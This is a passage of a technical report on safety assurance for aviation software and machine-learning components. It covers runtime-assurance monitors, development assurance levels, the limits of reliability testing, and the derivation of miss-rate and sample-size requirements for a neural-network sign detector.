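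Peterson and colleagues derived six requirements from this analysis. The flight control computers and both types of motor controller must each have a command lane and a monitor lane, and these lanes must be independent. The independence requirements are essential because the fault tree multiplies the lanes' failure probabilities. If 1% of the active computer's command lane failures also disabled its monitor lane, those failures would add about 3.9 × 10⁻⁸ per flight, which is still within the limit but 34 times the calculated total.

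### Architectures for learned components

Fenn and colleagues examined how well established aviation architectures would work with machine learning. Their main patterns, together with the redundant channels from the cargo aeroplane example, compare as follows:

| Architecture | What it protects against | Main difficulty with a learned component |
|---|---|---|
| Single channel | Nothing beyond the channel's own reliability | The component has to meet the whole requirement |
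| Similar channels, compared | Independent equipment failures | The models may share errors |
| Dissimilar channels, compared | Equipment failures and many shared errors | Their outputs may differ even when both are acceptable |
| One channel with a monitor | Wrong output | The aircraft loses the function when the monitor rejects the output |
| One channel with a backup | Loss of output | The component has to detect its own failure |
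| One channel with a monitor and a backup | Wrong output and loss of output | The monitor has to recognise every dangerous output in time |

A learned component is usually poor at detecting its own failures, so Fenn and colleagues favour combining a monitor with a backup. Engineers can then develop the monitor and the backup to level A and the complex function to level C, but only if they haven't already lowered the level because of a safeguard elsewhere in the aircraft.

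If the monitor checks the learned component's inputs, its designers need to know which inputs lead to bad outputs. If it checks only the outputs, they need to define a safe output without reference to the camera image. A separate sensor could check for conditions known to degrade the model, such as poor light. Jha, Rushby and Shankar, whose work Fenn and colleagues discuss, object that the main system's perception will surely be better equipped than the monitor's.

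This objection is weaker when the monitor's task is easier than that of the function it checks. The cargo aeroplane needs camera measurements accurate to about two metres to land well. On a three-degree approach, a height error of ten metres moves the touchdown point by about 190 metres, which still leaves it on the runway. The altimeter check therefore only has to catch height errors larger than ten metres. Monitoring a system that detects other aircraft is no easier than the detection task, because the monitor has to detect an aircraft to notice that the system missed it.

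Fenn and colleagues also assessed newer patterns, two of them from work on self-driving cars. One replaces a value with a safe worst-case figure when the model is too uncertain. This fails when the model's value is wrong but its estimated uncertainty is low. A variant reduces the safety margin in situations that appear low-risk, which conflicts with fail-safe design principles. Another pattern enlarges the box that a model draws around each detected object to ensure it contains the whole object, but this doesn't help with objects the model fails to detect.

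A third pattern uses a neural network for some inputs and a conventional lookup table for the rest. Its designers applied it to collision avoidance for unmanned aircraft, where the network saves memory and power. Fenn and colleagues treat the pattern as a single channel for safety purposes because only one part handles any given input, so the network must still meet the full assurance requirement.

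### Switching to a proven backup

Runtime assurance combines a complex function with a monitor and a proven backup. ASTM standard F3269 describes the method, for unmanned aircraft in its 2017 edition and for aircraft systems more generally in its 2021 edition. Fenn and colleagues find compelling evidence that runtime assurance works in aviation, and cite a system that automatically prevents aircraft from flying into the ground.

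Peterson and colleagues applied runtime assurance to automatic landing on the eCRM-001, and compared it with a baseline in which engineers develop all the landing software to the usual standard. In the runtime assurance version, the complex function is the automatic landing software. The backup is a simpler control mode that brings the aircraft to a hover, after which a trained pilot lands it. The monitor uses three nested sets of aircraft states, such as combinations of speed and distance from a wall:

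- The safe region contains every state that is acceptable in itself. In their example, the aircraft must stay at least 100 feet from any wall and out of a vortex ring state, in which a rotor descends into its own wake and the aircraft may drop or roll sharply.
- The recoverable region contains the states from which the backup can bring the aircraft to a hover within two seconds without leaving the safe region.
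- The permitted region contains the states from which even the worst possible command, lasting until the monitor's next check, would leave the aircraft in the recoverable region.

The monitor switches to the backup as soon as the aircraft leaves the permitted region. To find its edge, engineers first define *D*(*s*) as the distance from a state *s* to the edge of the safe region, with negative values outside it. If the backup takes over in state *s*, the aircraft's smallest margin during the recovery time *T* is:

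*g*(*s*) = min *D*(*R*(*s*, *t*)), for *t* between 0 and *T*

Here *R*(*s*, *t*) is the state of the aircraft *t* seconds after the switch. The engineers then consider every command *u* that the complex function could give for a time *τ* before the monitor reacts:

*h*(*s*) = min *g*(*σ*(*s*, *u*, *τ*)), over all commands *u*

Here *σ*(*s*, *u*, *τ*) is the state after that command. The monitor must switch when *h*(*s*) is zero or less. In the eCRM-001 example, *τ* is a tenth of a second. Peterson and colleagues show a case where even that short time matters. The aircraft starts in the recoverable region, the landing software wrongly commands full acceleration forward and down, and the aircraft is in a vortex ring state by the time the monitor reacts.

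The model treats the aircraft as a point with limited acceleration and ignores aerodynamics and control delays, so it demonstrates the method but does not establish real limits for the aircraft.

The formula for *h* does not depend on how the complex function works, because it covers every possible command. A company could therefore retrain or replace the function without recalculating the monitor's limits. Peterson and colleagues expect this to be the main benefit. For the first certification, they counted 880 software assurance activities for the baseline and 848 with runtime assurance, a reduction of less than 4%. With stricter assurance requirements, the figures were 1,024 and 983. For later updates, they estimated that runtime assurance might reduce the work by a factor of up to seven.

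The small initial saving could easily disappear, because the comparison counts activities rather than hours, and Peterson and colleagues expect defining the monitor's limits to take substantial work. They also found that runtime assurance would not change the PSSA results, although it might add requirements. This makes sense because their fault tree contains equipment failures, while the monitor is mainly meant to catch software errors.

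### Testing the monitor and backup

Fenn and colleagues say that runtime assurance can support a level A function only if the monitor detects every failure condition of the learned component in all operating conditions, and no failure of the component can disable the monitor. Separating the monitor from the component can meet the second requirement, but they doubt whether complete detection is feasible. Monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs are often learned components themselves. Inputs that look familiar but produce a wrong output are even harder to specify in advance. Hardware faults can also undermine a monitor. The FAA gives the example of an intermittent short circuit in the signal it monitors.

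Detection must also come early enough for the aeroplane to recover. Suppose both of the cargo aeroplane's cameras agree on a wrong height and the autopilot starts to descend at five metres per second. The comparator takes one second to withdraw the position, the aeroplane needs 20 metres of height to level off, and it must clear the road by ten metres. The safe region therefore starts at ten metres, the recoverable region at 30 and the permitted region at 35. But on a correct approach, the aeroplane passes through 35 metres about 370 metres before the start of the runway. If the comparator strictly enforced the 35-metre limit, it would trigger a go-around at that point on every approach.

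The engineers could switch off the check below 35 metres, but that would leave the aeroplane unprotected for about six seconds before it reaches the runway. If shared camera errors have a probability of 10⁻⁷ per flight and begin at random during a three-minute approach, the probability that one begins in those six seconds is about 3 × 10⁻⁹, which is three times the limit. A better option is to reduce the height the aeroplane can lose, by limiting how steeply the autopilot may descend near the ground or by making the check faster. They could instead give the aeroplane a backup that can complete the landing.

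The backup must be safe in every state where it might take over. A go-around may not be safe if an engine has failed or the fuel is low. The eCRM-001's hover is safe only until its batteries run down, and Peterson and colleagues rely on a trained pilot to land the aircraft before then. An uncrewed version would need landing software as its backup, and that software would have to be developed to the standard that runtime assurance was supposed to let the main software avoid.

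False alarms also create a hazard. Suppose the altimeter check wrongly rejects one approach in 1,000. The FAA puts the normal rate of go-arounds at seven in 10,000 flights and treats them as part of normal operation, so an occasional extra one is tolerable. Two false alarms in a row would force the aeroplane to divert. If false alarms are independent, the probability of this is 10⁻⁶, within the limit of 10⁻⁵ for losing the position and having to divert. But if one false alarm in ten has a lasting cause, such as a new building that is missing from the terrain map, the aeroplane has to divert once in 10,000 flights, which is ten times the limit.

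At that rate, there would also be 10,000 false alarms for every case in which both cameras agreed on a wrong height. Remote pilots would soon distrust the alarm, and the operator would want a less sensitive check. Raising the threshold from 10 to 15 metres would reduce false alarms, but an aeroplane with an undetected 15-metre error would touch down only about 14 metres past the start of the runway.

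## Setting requirements for software that has no failure rate

The fault trees for the cargo aeroplane's landing system contain failure rates for its equipment and an assumed rate for its learned models, but no rate for mistakes in conventional software, such as the comparator's. If the programmers stored each runway's elevation in a format that turns negative numbers into large positive ones, the altimeter check would work at every airport above sea level. At Amsterdam, where the runways are about three metres below sea level, it would reject every correct position. Because nothing has broken, replacing the computers would not help, and a spare computer running the same program would make the same mistake.

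Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argue that because software does not wear out, "reliability" is in one sense meaningless for it: a program is either correct or incorrect. Its failures still look random, because the inputs that trigger them arrive at random. If a program fails on a fraction *p* of its inputs and receives *K* inputs per hour, the probability of at least one failure in *t* hours is:

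1 − (1 − *p*)^(*Kt*) ≈ 1 − e^(−*Kpt*)

In a given environment, then, the software does have a failure rate of *Kp* per hour, but the rate depends on where the aeroplane flies. The elevation mistake has a failure rate of zero for an operator that never flies to Amsterdam, and one in 100 flights for an operator that makes every hundredth landing there. Engineers can't calculate the rate in advance because they would have to know about the mistake, in which case they would correct it.

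The FAA notes that engineers traditionally found design mistakes through exhaustive tests and inspection, which may still be enough for simple systems. Even the comparator is too complex for exhaustive testing. If it receives three heights, each stored as a 16-bit number, there are 2⁴⁸ combinations, and testing them all at a million per second would take about nine years. For systems too complex to test this way, the FAA lets engineers rely on development assurance instead.

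### Levels for functions and items

A development assurance level (DAL) sets how rigorous development must be. Level A corresponds to a catastrophic failure condition, B to hazardous, C to major, D to minor and E to no safety effect.

Engineers assign development assurance levels to both functions and items. A function's level governs the work on its requirements, such as deciding how large a height disagreement the comparator may tolerate. An item's level governs how a supplier develops a piece of software or electronic hardware to meet those requirements. If the safe threshold is 10 metres, an engineer who specifies 100 has made an error in the function, while a programmer who types 100 when the requirement says 10 has made an error in the item.

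An item that contributes to several failure conditions needs the highest level that any of them requires. If an error in one function or item could cause a catastrophic condition by itself, that function or item needs level A. If the condition can occur only through errors in two independent contributors, engineers may develop one to level A and the other to at least C, or both to B. They may develop further contributors to C, as in the combinations A, C, C and B, B, C, C that the manufacturer Thales cited in EASA's *Comment-Response Document 2016-07* (2017).

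Two copies of the same program count as one contributor, however well engineers separate the computers. Syiad Al-Duri, another commenter, pointed out that a failure typically affects one item at a time, while a development error can defeat several identical items at once. A catastrophic condition can therefore arise without any failure. If two teams write different programs from the same requirements, the programs may qualify for lower levels, but the function stays at level A because a mistake in the requirements would affect both programs.

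In the cargo aeroplane, an undetected wrong height is catastrophic when the link is lost. It can occur only if there are errors in both the camera software, which both channels share, and the altimeter check. The engineers would probably develop the check to level A and the camera software to level C, because the check is much simpler.

The engineers then have to consider the camera software's other failure conditions. If the link is lost, a position that is one second old is hazardous. The altimeter check would miss it, because the height is wrong by only about three metres, so the camera software would need level B. To keep the software at level C, the engineers could have the comparator measure each position's age with its own clock and reject old ones. The announced total loss of position permits level C only because the fallback runway made that condition major. The camera computers'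 failure rates don't affect the level, because the assignment rules don't use probabilities.

SAE published these rules in ARP4754A in 2010. In the 2023 revisions, it kept the general principles in ARP4754B and moved the details of assigning levels to ARP4761A, which also covers the assessments that determine the severity classes.

Companies may still encounter both editions of ARP4754. The FAA still lists *Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2011), the circular in which it recognised ARP4754A, as active guidance. EASA's *Proposed CM-DASA-002 Issue 01* includes a section on gaps between the European equivalents of the two editions that companies need to address for levels A to C. In June 2026, SAE issued a clarification notice for parts of ARP4754B that companies may find hard to apply.

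### What each level requires

Software suppliers work to DO-178C, a standard from the US organisation RTCA. It lists objectives, which are results the supplier must demonstrate. For some objectives, someone other than the author must check the work.

| Level | Objectives | With an independent check | What the tests must exercise in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 30 | Every condition, shown to affect its decision |
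| B | 69 | 18 | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | 26 | 2 | No requirement |
| E | 0 | 0 | No requirement |

The objectives cover planning, development, verification, version control, quality assurance and dealings with the regulator. The largest increase is from level D to level C. At level D, the supplier tests the software against high-level requirements, which state what it must do. At level C, the supplier must also write low-level requirements, detailed enough to program from, and review the code against them.

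Level A adds only two objectives to level B, though it also adds 12 independent checks. One of the two concerns machine code that the compiler produced and that nobody can trace to the source code. The other is modified condition/decision coverage, in which tests show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose the comparator withdraws the position if the altimeter disagrees with both cameras, or if both cameras report a fault, but only during an approach. Four tests are enough:

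| Test | Altimeter disagrees | Cameras report a fault | On approach | Position withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | No | No | No |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the altimeter reading, tests 2 and 3 only in the camera fault, and tests 1 and 4 only in the phase of flight. Test 3 alone would meet the coverage requirement for level C by executing the withdrawal statement, and tests 2 and 3 would meet the one for level B by producing both outcomes. Neither set would reveal that the programmer had typed 100 metres instead of 10 in the altimeter comparison. Suppliers must also test every requirement, so they would probably find this mistake at level B too. The stricter coverage is a safeguard in case those tests leave something out.

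### How much testing can show

Instead of relying on a process, engineers could try to measure the failure rate of the finished software. If the rate is λ, the probability of no failure in *T* hours is e^(−λ*T*). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no more than 10⁻⁹ per hour, they need a test so long that software exactly at the limit would have only a 5% chance of passing:

*T* = −ln(0.05) ÷ 10⁻⁹ ≈ 3 × 10⁹ hours

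A thousand aircraft flying continuously would need about 340 years to accumulate the required hours. If the software failed once during that time, the required total would rise to about 4.7 × 10⁹ hours. For a major condition, with a limit of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, 300,000 hours would be enough, and 100 test computers could complete them in about four months.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar result by asking what an observer with no prior opinion should believe. After *t*₀ hours without failure, the probability that the software survives another *t* hours is:

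*t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 failure-free hours, there is an even chance of a failure in the next 1,000. An observer who starts with a strong belief in the software can reach a stronger conclusion, but mostly because of that belief. In one example, a 1,000-hour test supports a median time to failure of a million hours only if the observer essentially believed that figure already.

One shortcut researchers have tried is the reliability growth model, which predicts how reliable a program will become from the times between failures as programmers find and fix bugs. Butler and Finelli fitted such a model to a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after one fix to 0.0008 after six. To have no more than a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing in ten hours at ten inputs per second, a program can fail on at most 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ of its inputs. If the fitted trend continued, the programmers would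 have to remove 23 bugs to reach that rate, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Another approach is to have separate teams write several versions and let the computers vote. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs, and they failed together far more often than independent versions would. Inputs that are difficult for one team tend to be difficult for others, much as low sun was for both camera models. Testing cannot rule out rarer joint failures. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, independence implies a joint failure rate of 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. The true rate could be 10⁻⁷ per hour, and a 100-year test would still probably show no joint failure.

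Faster computers have weakened the argument that testing would take too long. If 10,000 simulators each ran the cargo aeroplane's three-minute approach at 100 times normal speed, they would complete three billion approaches in about six days. But Littlewood and Strigini (2011) point out in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the results then depend on the test equipment and on whatever judges the software's answers. If the simulator leaves out a condition that occurs once in a million approaches, and the software always fails in that condition, the test shows no failures even though the true rate is 10⁻⁶ per approach. On one-hour flights, that is a thousand times the limit for catastrophic failures.

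Despite these results, Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Ashmore therefore expects standards to omit such measurement, and warns that companies that merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Littlewood and Strigini say they never proposed a fixed numerical limit on the reliability that engineers can demonstrate.

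Engineers can also design the system so that no single program needs extreme reliability. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines for British nuclear plants under which engineers may never assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. In the cargo aeroplane, the altimeter check is allowed to miss one in 1,000 of the wrong heights on which both cameras agree. About 3,000 tests without a miss would show with 95% confidence that the check meets this requirement, provided the test cases resemble the cameras' real errors.

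### What a level proves

Level A should not be read as a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, even though levels correspond to severity. A commenter from the University of York told EASA that companies often try to convert levels into probabilities, and called this "theoretically and practically incorrect". The commenter supported a plan in EASA's *NPA 2016-07* (2016) to state the link between severity and levels in its guidance, with a note that levels and probabilities do not correlate. Airbus objected that this would turn the assignment of a level into a safety objective, and EASA withdrew the plan. EASA still held that an objective such as "extremely improbable" translates into a level of confidence in the development process.

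How much confidence a process deserves depends on its results. Littlewood and Strigini consider a method that has succeeded in all *n* of its past uses. For an observer with no prior opinion, the probability that it succeeds next time is:

(*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2)

After ten successes, the next product still has a 1 in 12 chance of falling short. Even this estimate assumes that the ten earlier products met the 10⁻⁹ limit, which nobody could have confirmed by testing. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini still found little hard evidence that recommended practices improve the chances of success. The industry had also not recorded data such as how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false.

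The service record of airliners is some evidence that the process works. The 737 fleet flew more than 240 million hours in the 17 years of stall warning data discussed earlier. If no coding error caused a catastrophe in that time, the record would support a rate below about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour with 95% confidence. That bound is 12 times the limit for one failure condition, and the calculation ignores changes to the software. A good record is also a much weaker reason to trust the process for new functions, such as choosing an emergency landing area, than for familiar ones, because engineers have no accepted measure of how similar two programs are.

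Littlewood and Strigini suggest treating good practice as evidence that the software may be perfect (free of faults) rather than as evidence of a particular failure rate. Suppose engineers were 99.9% confident that a program had no dangerous fault, and tests showed that any remaining fault would cause a catastrophe no more than once in a million hours. The average probability of a catastrophe would then be at most 10⁻⁹ per hour, as the limit requires.

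The risk would still differ from that of equipment failures at the same rate. In the earlier fleet of 1,000 airliners, which fly 75 million hours in all, equipment failures at the limit have about a 7% chance of causing an accident. The software has at least a 99.9% chance of causing no accidents, but in the remaining case the fault could cause up to 75 accidents unless someone found and corrected it. Nobody has the data to justify the 99.9%, but the calculation shows what engineers would have to demonstrate.

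Code with no errors can still implement a wrong requirement. *Identify Safety Issues in Integration of Complex Digital Systems* (Wilkinson, Hall and colleagues, 2020) examines accidents in which a fault or design error in one system spread to others. The other systems typically reacted as designed. In 2008, a faulty sensor unit on a Qantas A330 sent spikes of false angle-of-attack data to the flight control system, which abruptly pitched the nose down. Fifty-three people went to hospital, 12 of them with serious injuries. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that the flight control system did not adequately check whether the data were reasonable. They argue that DO-178C does not help in such cases, because the software meets its requirements.

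The FAA answers that development assurance also requires developers to validate requirements, which means checking that they are complete and correct. On the 737 MAX, for example, validation should have led developers to question the requirement that let MCAS act on a single sensor. This answer describes the process accurately, and it explains why functions, as well as items, have assurance levels. But validation depends on people noticing what is missing, because no measure reveals unwritten requirements the way test coverage can reveal untested code.

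### Why trained weights are different

From level C upwards, suppliers trace each high-level requirement to low-level requirements and then to code, and back again. A reviewer can then check which requirement any line of code serves, and the supplier has to remove or justify any line that serves none. Tracing helps to find both missing and unintended functions.

Suppose the camera system's model has ten million weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A reviewer learns nothing useful by examining a single weight. It may affect the model's response to almost any picture, and training gave it its value because that value reduced the error on the training images. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021) explains that data essentially determine how a learned component behaves, while instructions determine how a conventional program behaves.

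Test coverage also loses most of its value. The program that runs the model mostly repeats the same multiplications and additions, so a few images may exercise every statement and decision in it. The supplier could trace and test this program to level A without learning whether the model can find a wet runway in low sun.

The supplier can still test the model against a high-level requirement, such as reporting the height to within two metres. That might be enough at level D, where low-level requirements aren't needed. But the camera software contributes to a catastrophic condition, so under the assignment rules it must be at least level C, even when paired with a level A check. The engineers need another way to connect the model's requirements to its behaviour. New guidance for machine learning is meant to provide one through requirements on the training data and the learning process.

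## Deriving performance requirements for a learned component

The cargo aeroplane's fault trees use an assumed rate of 10⁻⁵ wrong height reports per flight hour for each camera channel. The comparator's software has only an assurance level, but the camera model needs both an assurance level and a probability budget. Engineers then have to turn that budget into a requirement a supplier can train and test for, such as the share of pictures in which the model may miss the runway.

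### Why a learned component can have a failure probability

Once training has finished, a model is as repeatable as any other program. It always gives the same answer to the same picture, whether the answer is right or wrong. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, still defines a failure probability for it, because each input arrives with some frequency:

*P*(failure) = Σ *I*(*x*) × *P*(*x*)

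The sum covers every possible input *x*. *I*(*x*) is 1 if the model's answer to *x* is wrong and 0 if it is right, and *P*(*x*) is the probability that *x* occurs. In the earlier example, one approach in 1,000 had low sun on a wet runway, and the camera model was wrong in 1% of those approaches. Its failure probability was therefore 0.001 × 0.01, or 10⁻⁵ per approach.

Conventional software has a failure rate in the same sense as a learned component, but engineers aim to leave no mistakes in the software. A trained model is seldom right about every image it has not seen before, so some errors remain even when the developers have done everything properly. Engineers can estimate how common these errors are without knowing which images cause them, and allow for them in a fault tree.

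Pai expects regulators to require both an assurance level and a probability budget for learned components. Standard practice puts only hardware failures at the bottom of a quantitative fault tree, so Pai has to add a new kind of event, "insufficient performance" of the learned component. This addition is reasonable because without it, the tree would treat the output of the cargo aeroplane's cameras as correct whenever their electronics work.

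### A braking system that detects signs

*Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024) assesses a system for taxiing aircraft. The system uses a forward-facing camera and a neural network to detect the no-entry signs that mark restricted areas, and it can alert the crew or apply the brakes. Pai adapted the example and considered only the alert.

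A missing alert is minor because the pilot is already watching for signs and the system is a backup in case the pilot is distracted. The limit for a minor condition is 10⁻³ per flight hour, or 4 × 10⁻³ for the assumed four-hour flight. Dmitriev and colleagues allocated a tenth of that, 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight, to signs that the system fails to detect. An aircraft passes two no-entry signs per flight on average, so the limit is 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign. Pai treats each encounter with a sign as one taxi operation.

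The time available for detection depends on how quickly the aircraft can stop. It taxis at up to 15.4 m/s, the pilot takes three seconds to react, and the brakes slow the aircraft at 6 m/s². Stopping therefore takes about 66 metres. The system must be able to detect a sign from 85 metres away, which leaves 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, for detection. It processes 12 images in this time and confirms a sign if the network has detected one in at least six of them, which need not be consecutive.

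The system misses the sign if the network misses it in seven or more images. If the network misses each image with probability *p*, independently of the others, the number of misses follows a binomial distribution:

*P*(missed sign) = Σ C(12, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(12−*i*), for *i* from 7 to 12

Here C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* of the 12 images the network misses. With *p* = 0.1, the first term is:

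792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵ ≈ 4.7 × 10⁻⁵

Eight misses add about 3.2 × 10⁻⁶, and the remaining terms are negligible. The total is 5.0 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the budget. The total reaches the full budget of 2 × 10⁻⁴ at *p* = 0.124. The result is very sensitive to *p*. A network that missed one image in five would miss a sign with probability 3.9 × 10⁻³, almost 80 times the probability for a network that missed one in ten.

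Pai therefore requires the network to miss no more than one image in ten during testing, which is equivalent to a recall (the share of real signs detected) of at least 0.9, and sets its maximum true miss rate at 0.124. For a yes-or-no detector, the true miss rate is the same as the generalisation error, which machine learning developers already use to measure how often a model is wrong on new data. A supplier can work with these figures more easily than with "2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation", which gives little guidance on how to train a network.

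Another of Pai's requirements is harder to use. It limits the share of missed images in a set of 12 to 0.187, which is the expected share plus one standard deviation. A set with three misses exceeds this limit, although the system would still confirm the sign. A network that misses each image independently with probability 0.1 would exceed the limit in 11% of sets.

### How many images the test needs

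The miss rate in a test differs somewhat from the true rate, because the test uses only a sample of images. Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality to work out how large the sample must be. If the difference may exceed a tolerance *ε* with a probability of no more than *δ*, the number of independent samples needed is:

*n* ≥ ln(2 ÷ *δ*) ÷ (2*ε*²)

Pai sets *δ* to 10⁻³, the order of magnitude of the limit for a minor condition. The tolerance is half the gap between the break-even rate and the required rate:

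*ε* = 0.5 × (0.124 − 0.1) = 0.012

*n* ≥ ln(2,000) ÷ (2 × 0.012²) ≈ 26,400

If the network misses 10% of these images, its true miss rate is very probably below 11.2%, which leaves some margin before 12.4%. The probability *δ* is how often such a test misleads the engineers, so there is no strong reason for it to have the same order of magnitude as the component's failure rate.

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any distribution of errors, which makes it pessimistic. Pai suggests using the normal approximation to the binomial distribution where its assumptions hold, which would reduce the sample to about 6,800. With either method, the sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the tolerance. A supplier who wanted to pass with a miss rate of 0.11 instead of 0.1 would have a tolerance of 0.007 and would need about 77,600 samples by Hoeffding's inequality.

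### Changes to the original assessment

Dmitriev and colleagues used a Poisson distribution instead of a binomial one. They required five detections out of 12 and allowed the network to miss up to 19% of images. Pai calls their justification for these choices weak and notes that they acknowledged that the binomial distribution is more precise. With five detections required, the system misses a sign when the network misses eight or more of the 12 images. At a miss rate of 0.19, the binomial probability of this is 4.0 × 10⁻⁴, twice the budget.

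Pai also corrected the fault tree by moving signs missed by the network from one of its two failure conditions, loss of the alert, to the other, malfunction of the alert. Dmitriev and colleagues had put them under loss, but the network can miss a sign while every part of the system is running and available. Pai also counts an alert given when there is no restricted area ahead as a malfunction.

The correction does not change the budget, because both failure conditions are minor. It could matter a great deal in a system where the two conditions have different severity classes. For example, if engineers had recorded an undetected wrong height as an announced loss in the first FHA for the cargo aeroplane with its link lost, they would have set its permitted frequency 100 times too high.

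Pai also corrects where the learned component ends. Dmitriev and colleagues treated the rule that counts detections as tracking and assigned it to the braking controller. Pai includes the rule in the learned component because it only confirms a detection and does not follow an object from image to image. The budget of 2 × 10⁻⁴ then applies to the network and the counting rule together, so developers can adjust one to suit the other.

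### When the images fail together

The binomial formula assumes that misses in the 12 images are independent. But the aircraft moves only about 1.6 metres between images, so glare that hides a sign in one image will probably hide it in the next. In the worst case, the network either detects the sign in all 12 images or misses it in all 12. With a miss rate of 0.1 per image, the system would then miss one sign in ten, which is 500 times the budget.

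The budget fails under much milder assumptions too. Suppose one sign in ten is dirty or badly lit, and the network misses half the images of such a sign, independently. For the other signs it misses 5.6% of images. The overall miss rate is still 0.1, so the network passes the test. But the system misses 39% of the difficult signs:

0.1 × 0.39 ≈ 0.039

This is more than 190 times the budget. Signs that the network cannot detect at all would also use up the whole budget if they appeared in one of every 5,000 encounters, though they would add only 0.0002 to the miss rate per image.

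Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent, but argues that the binomial model only sets the requirements and that engineers must verify the finished component with realistic, correlated sequences of images. Pai also argues that random errors lie between the best case, a component that is always right, and the worst, one that is always wrong. On this view, requirements derived from random errors are the minimum and meet the budget "by construction", and any component that satisfies them will also meet the budget.

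The first answer is sound, but it gives up most of the derivation's apparent benefit. Pai's list of requirements includes the budget, so a component that meets the entire list meets the budget. The requirements on individual images alone do not guarantee this. The network in the example with difficult signs also lies between the best and worst cases, and it satisfies the requirement of 0.1 but exceeds the budget by a wide margin. The phrase "by construction" is therefore accurate only for an idealised component whose errors are independent. For a real component, 0.1 is a useful design target and a rough guide to how good the network has to be.

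Engineers can test the budget directly by counting missed signs instead of missed images. They would need about 15,000 encounters without a miss to show with 95% confidence that the probability of missing a sign is no more than 2 × 10⁻⁴. Pai's method already calls for more samples than that, 26,400, and requires them to be independent. Images from the same encounter are not independent, so the samples should come from 26,400 encounters rather than from 2,200 encounters with 12 images each. If the engineers keep all 12 images from every encounter, they can use the same data for both tests. With 26,400 encounters, they could accept one missed sign and still show that the component meets the budget.

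A hundred aircraft, each making four flights a day and passing two signs per flight, would encounter 26,400 signs in 33 days. But many of these would be the same signs at the same airports in the same month's weather, so there would be far fewer independent samples.

### Stricter limits

The example is easy partly because the failure condition is minor. The table below applies Pai's method to more severe conditions. The budget falls in line with the airliner limits, and the rule of six detections in 12 stays the same. The tolerance stays proportional to the break-even rate, and *δ* equals the figure in the limit. The last column gives the number of encounters, with no sign missed, needed to demonstrate the budget directly with 95% confidence.

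| Severity class | Budget per sign | Break-even miss rate per image | Independent samples (Pai's method) | Encounters without a missed sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.124 | 26,400 | 15,000 |
| Major | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.062 | 172,000 | 1.5 million |
| Hazardous | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.031 | 920,000 | 150 million |
| Catastrophic | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.016 | 4.5 million | 15 billion |

The budget is a million times stricter for a catastrophic condition than for a minor one, but Pai's method needs only about 170 times as many samples. A network that missed one image in 80 would appear good enough for a catastrophic condition. The number of samples grows this slowly only because the method assumes that the images fail independently, which is less likely to be true as the budget gets stricter. With a budget of 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, one sign in five billion that the network cannot detect would use up the whole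 budget.

If the images always failed together, the network's miss rate alone would have to meet the budget, and the tolerance in Hoeffding's inequality would have to shrink accordingly. Even the minor condition would then need about ten billion samples, and every tenfold reduction in the budget would require about 100 times as many.

The severity class could easily change, because it depends on what the aircraft does with the network's output. TUM Institute of Flight System Dynamics' *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications* considers a similar network, which detects airport signs, in three systems. The one that announces signs to a pilot is level D. The one that can also make an emergency stop, which the pilot can override, is level C. The one for uncrewed aircraft that taxi themselves is level A or B. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) describes how developers upgraded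 the system to level C by combining assurance techniques specific to machine learning with safeguards in the architecture. For an autonomous aircraft, where no person is watching for the sign, Pai's derivation is best read as a demonstration of the method.

### False alarms

Pai considers only situations with a no-entry sign, and assumes that the scene contains nothing else the network could mistake for one. Pai acknowledges that this makes the requirements too optimistic, and plans to add false detections in later work.

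False alarms could be the harder problem, because the aircraft passes only two no-entry signs per flight but a false alarm can occur at any time while it is taxiing. Suppose the network wrongly detects a sign in one in ten images, again independently. The probability of six or more false detections in a set of 12 images is then 5.4 × 10⁻⁴. Ten minutes of taxiing contain about 500 such sets, so the crew would get a false alert roughly once in every four taxi operations. Reducing this to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation would require the network to wrongly detect a sign in no more than about 3% of images.

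Requiring five detections instead of six, as Dmitriev and colleagues do, lets the system tolerate a higher miss rate, but in this example it gives eight times as many false alerts. A calculation of missed signs does not show that increase. If the system also applied the brakes, engineers would have to assess the effects of unexpected stops and give them a separate budget.

### Defining the operating conditions

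A component's failure probability depends on *P*(*x*), the frequency of each input, so it can change with operating conditions. Engineers therefore have to specify those conditions in the component's operational design domain (ODD). For a runway detector, the ODD might cover weather, time of day, runway types and the range of approach angles.

The failure probability depends on how common each permitted condition is, so a list of the conditions is not enough. Durand and colleagues define the ODD as an exhaustive list of conditions together with their expected proportions. Pai also calls for a careful description of how the inputs are distributed. Engineers choose the level of detail. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for defining the ODD, which produced a more detailed ODD for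 a collision avoidance system than earlier attempts had.

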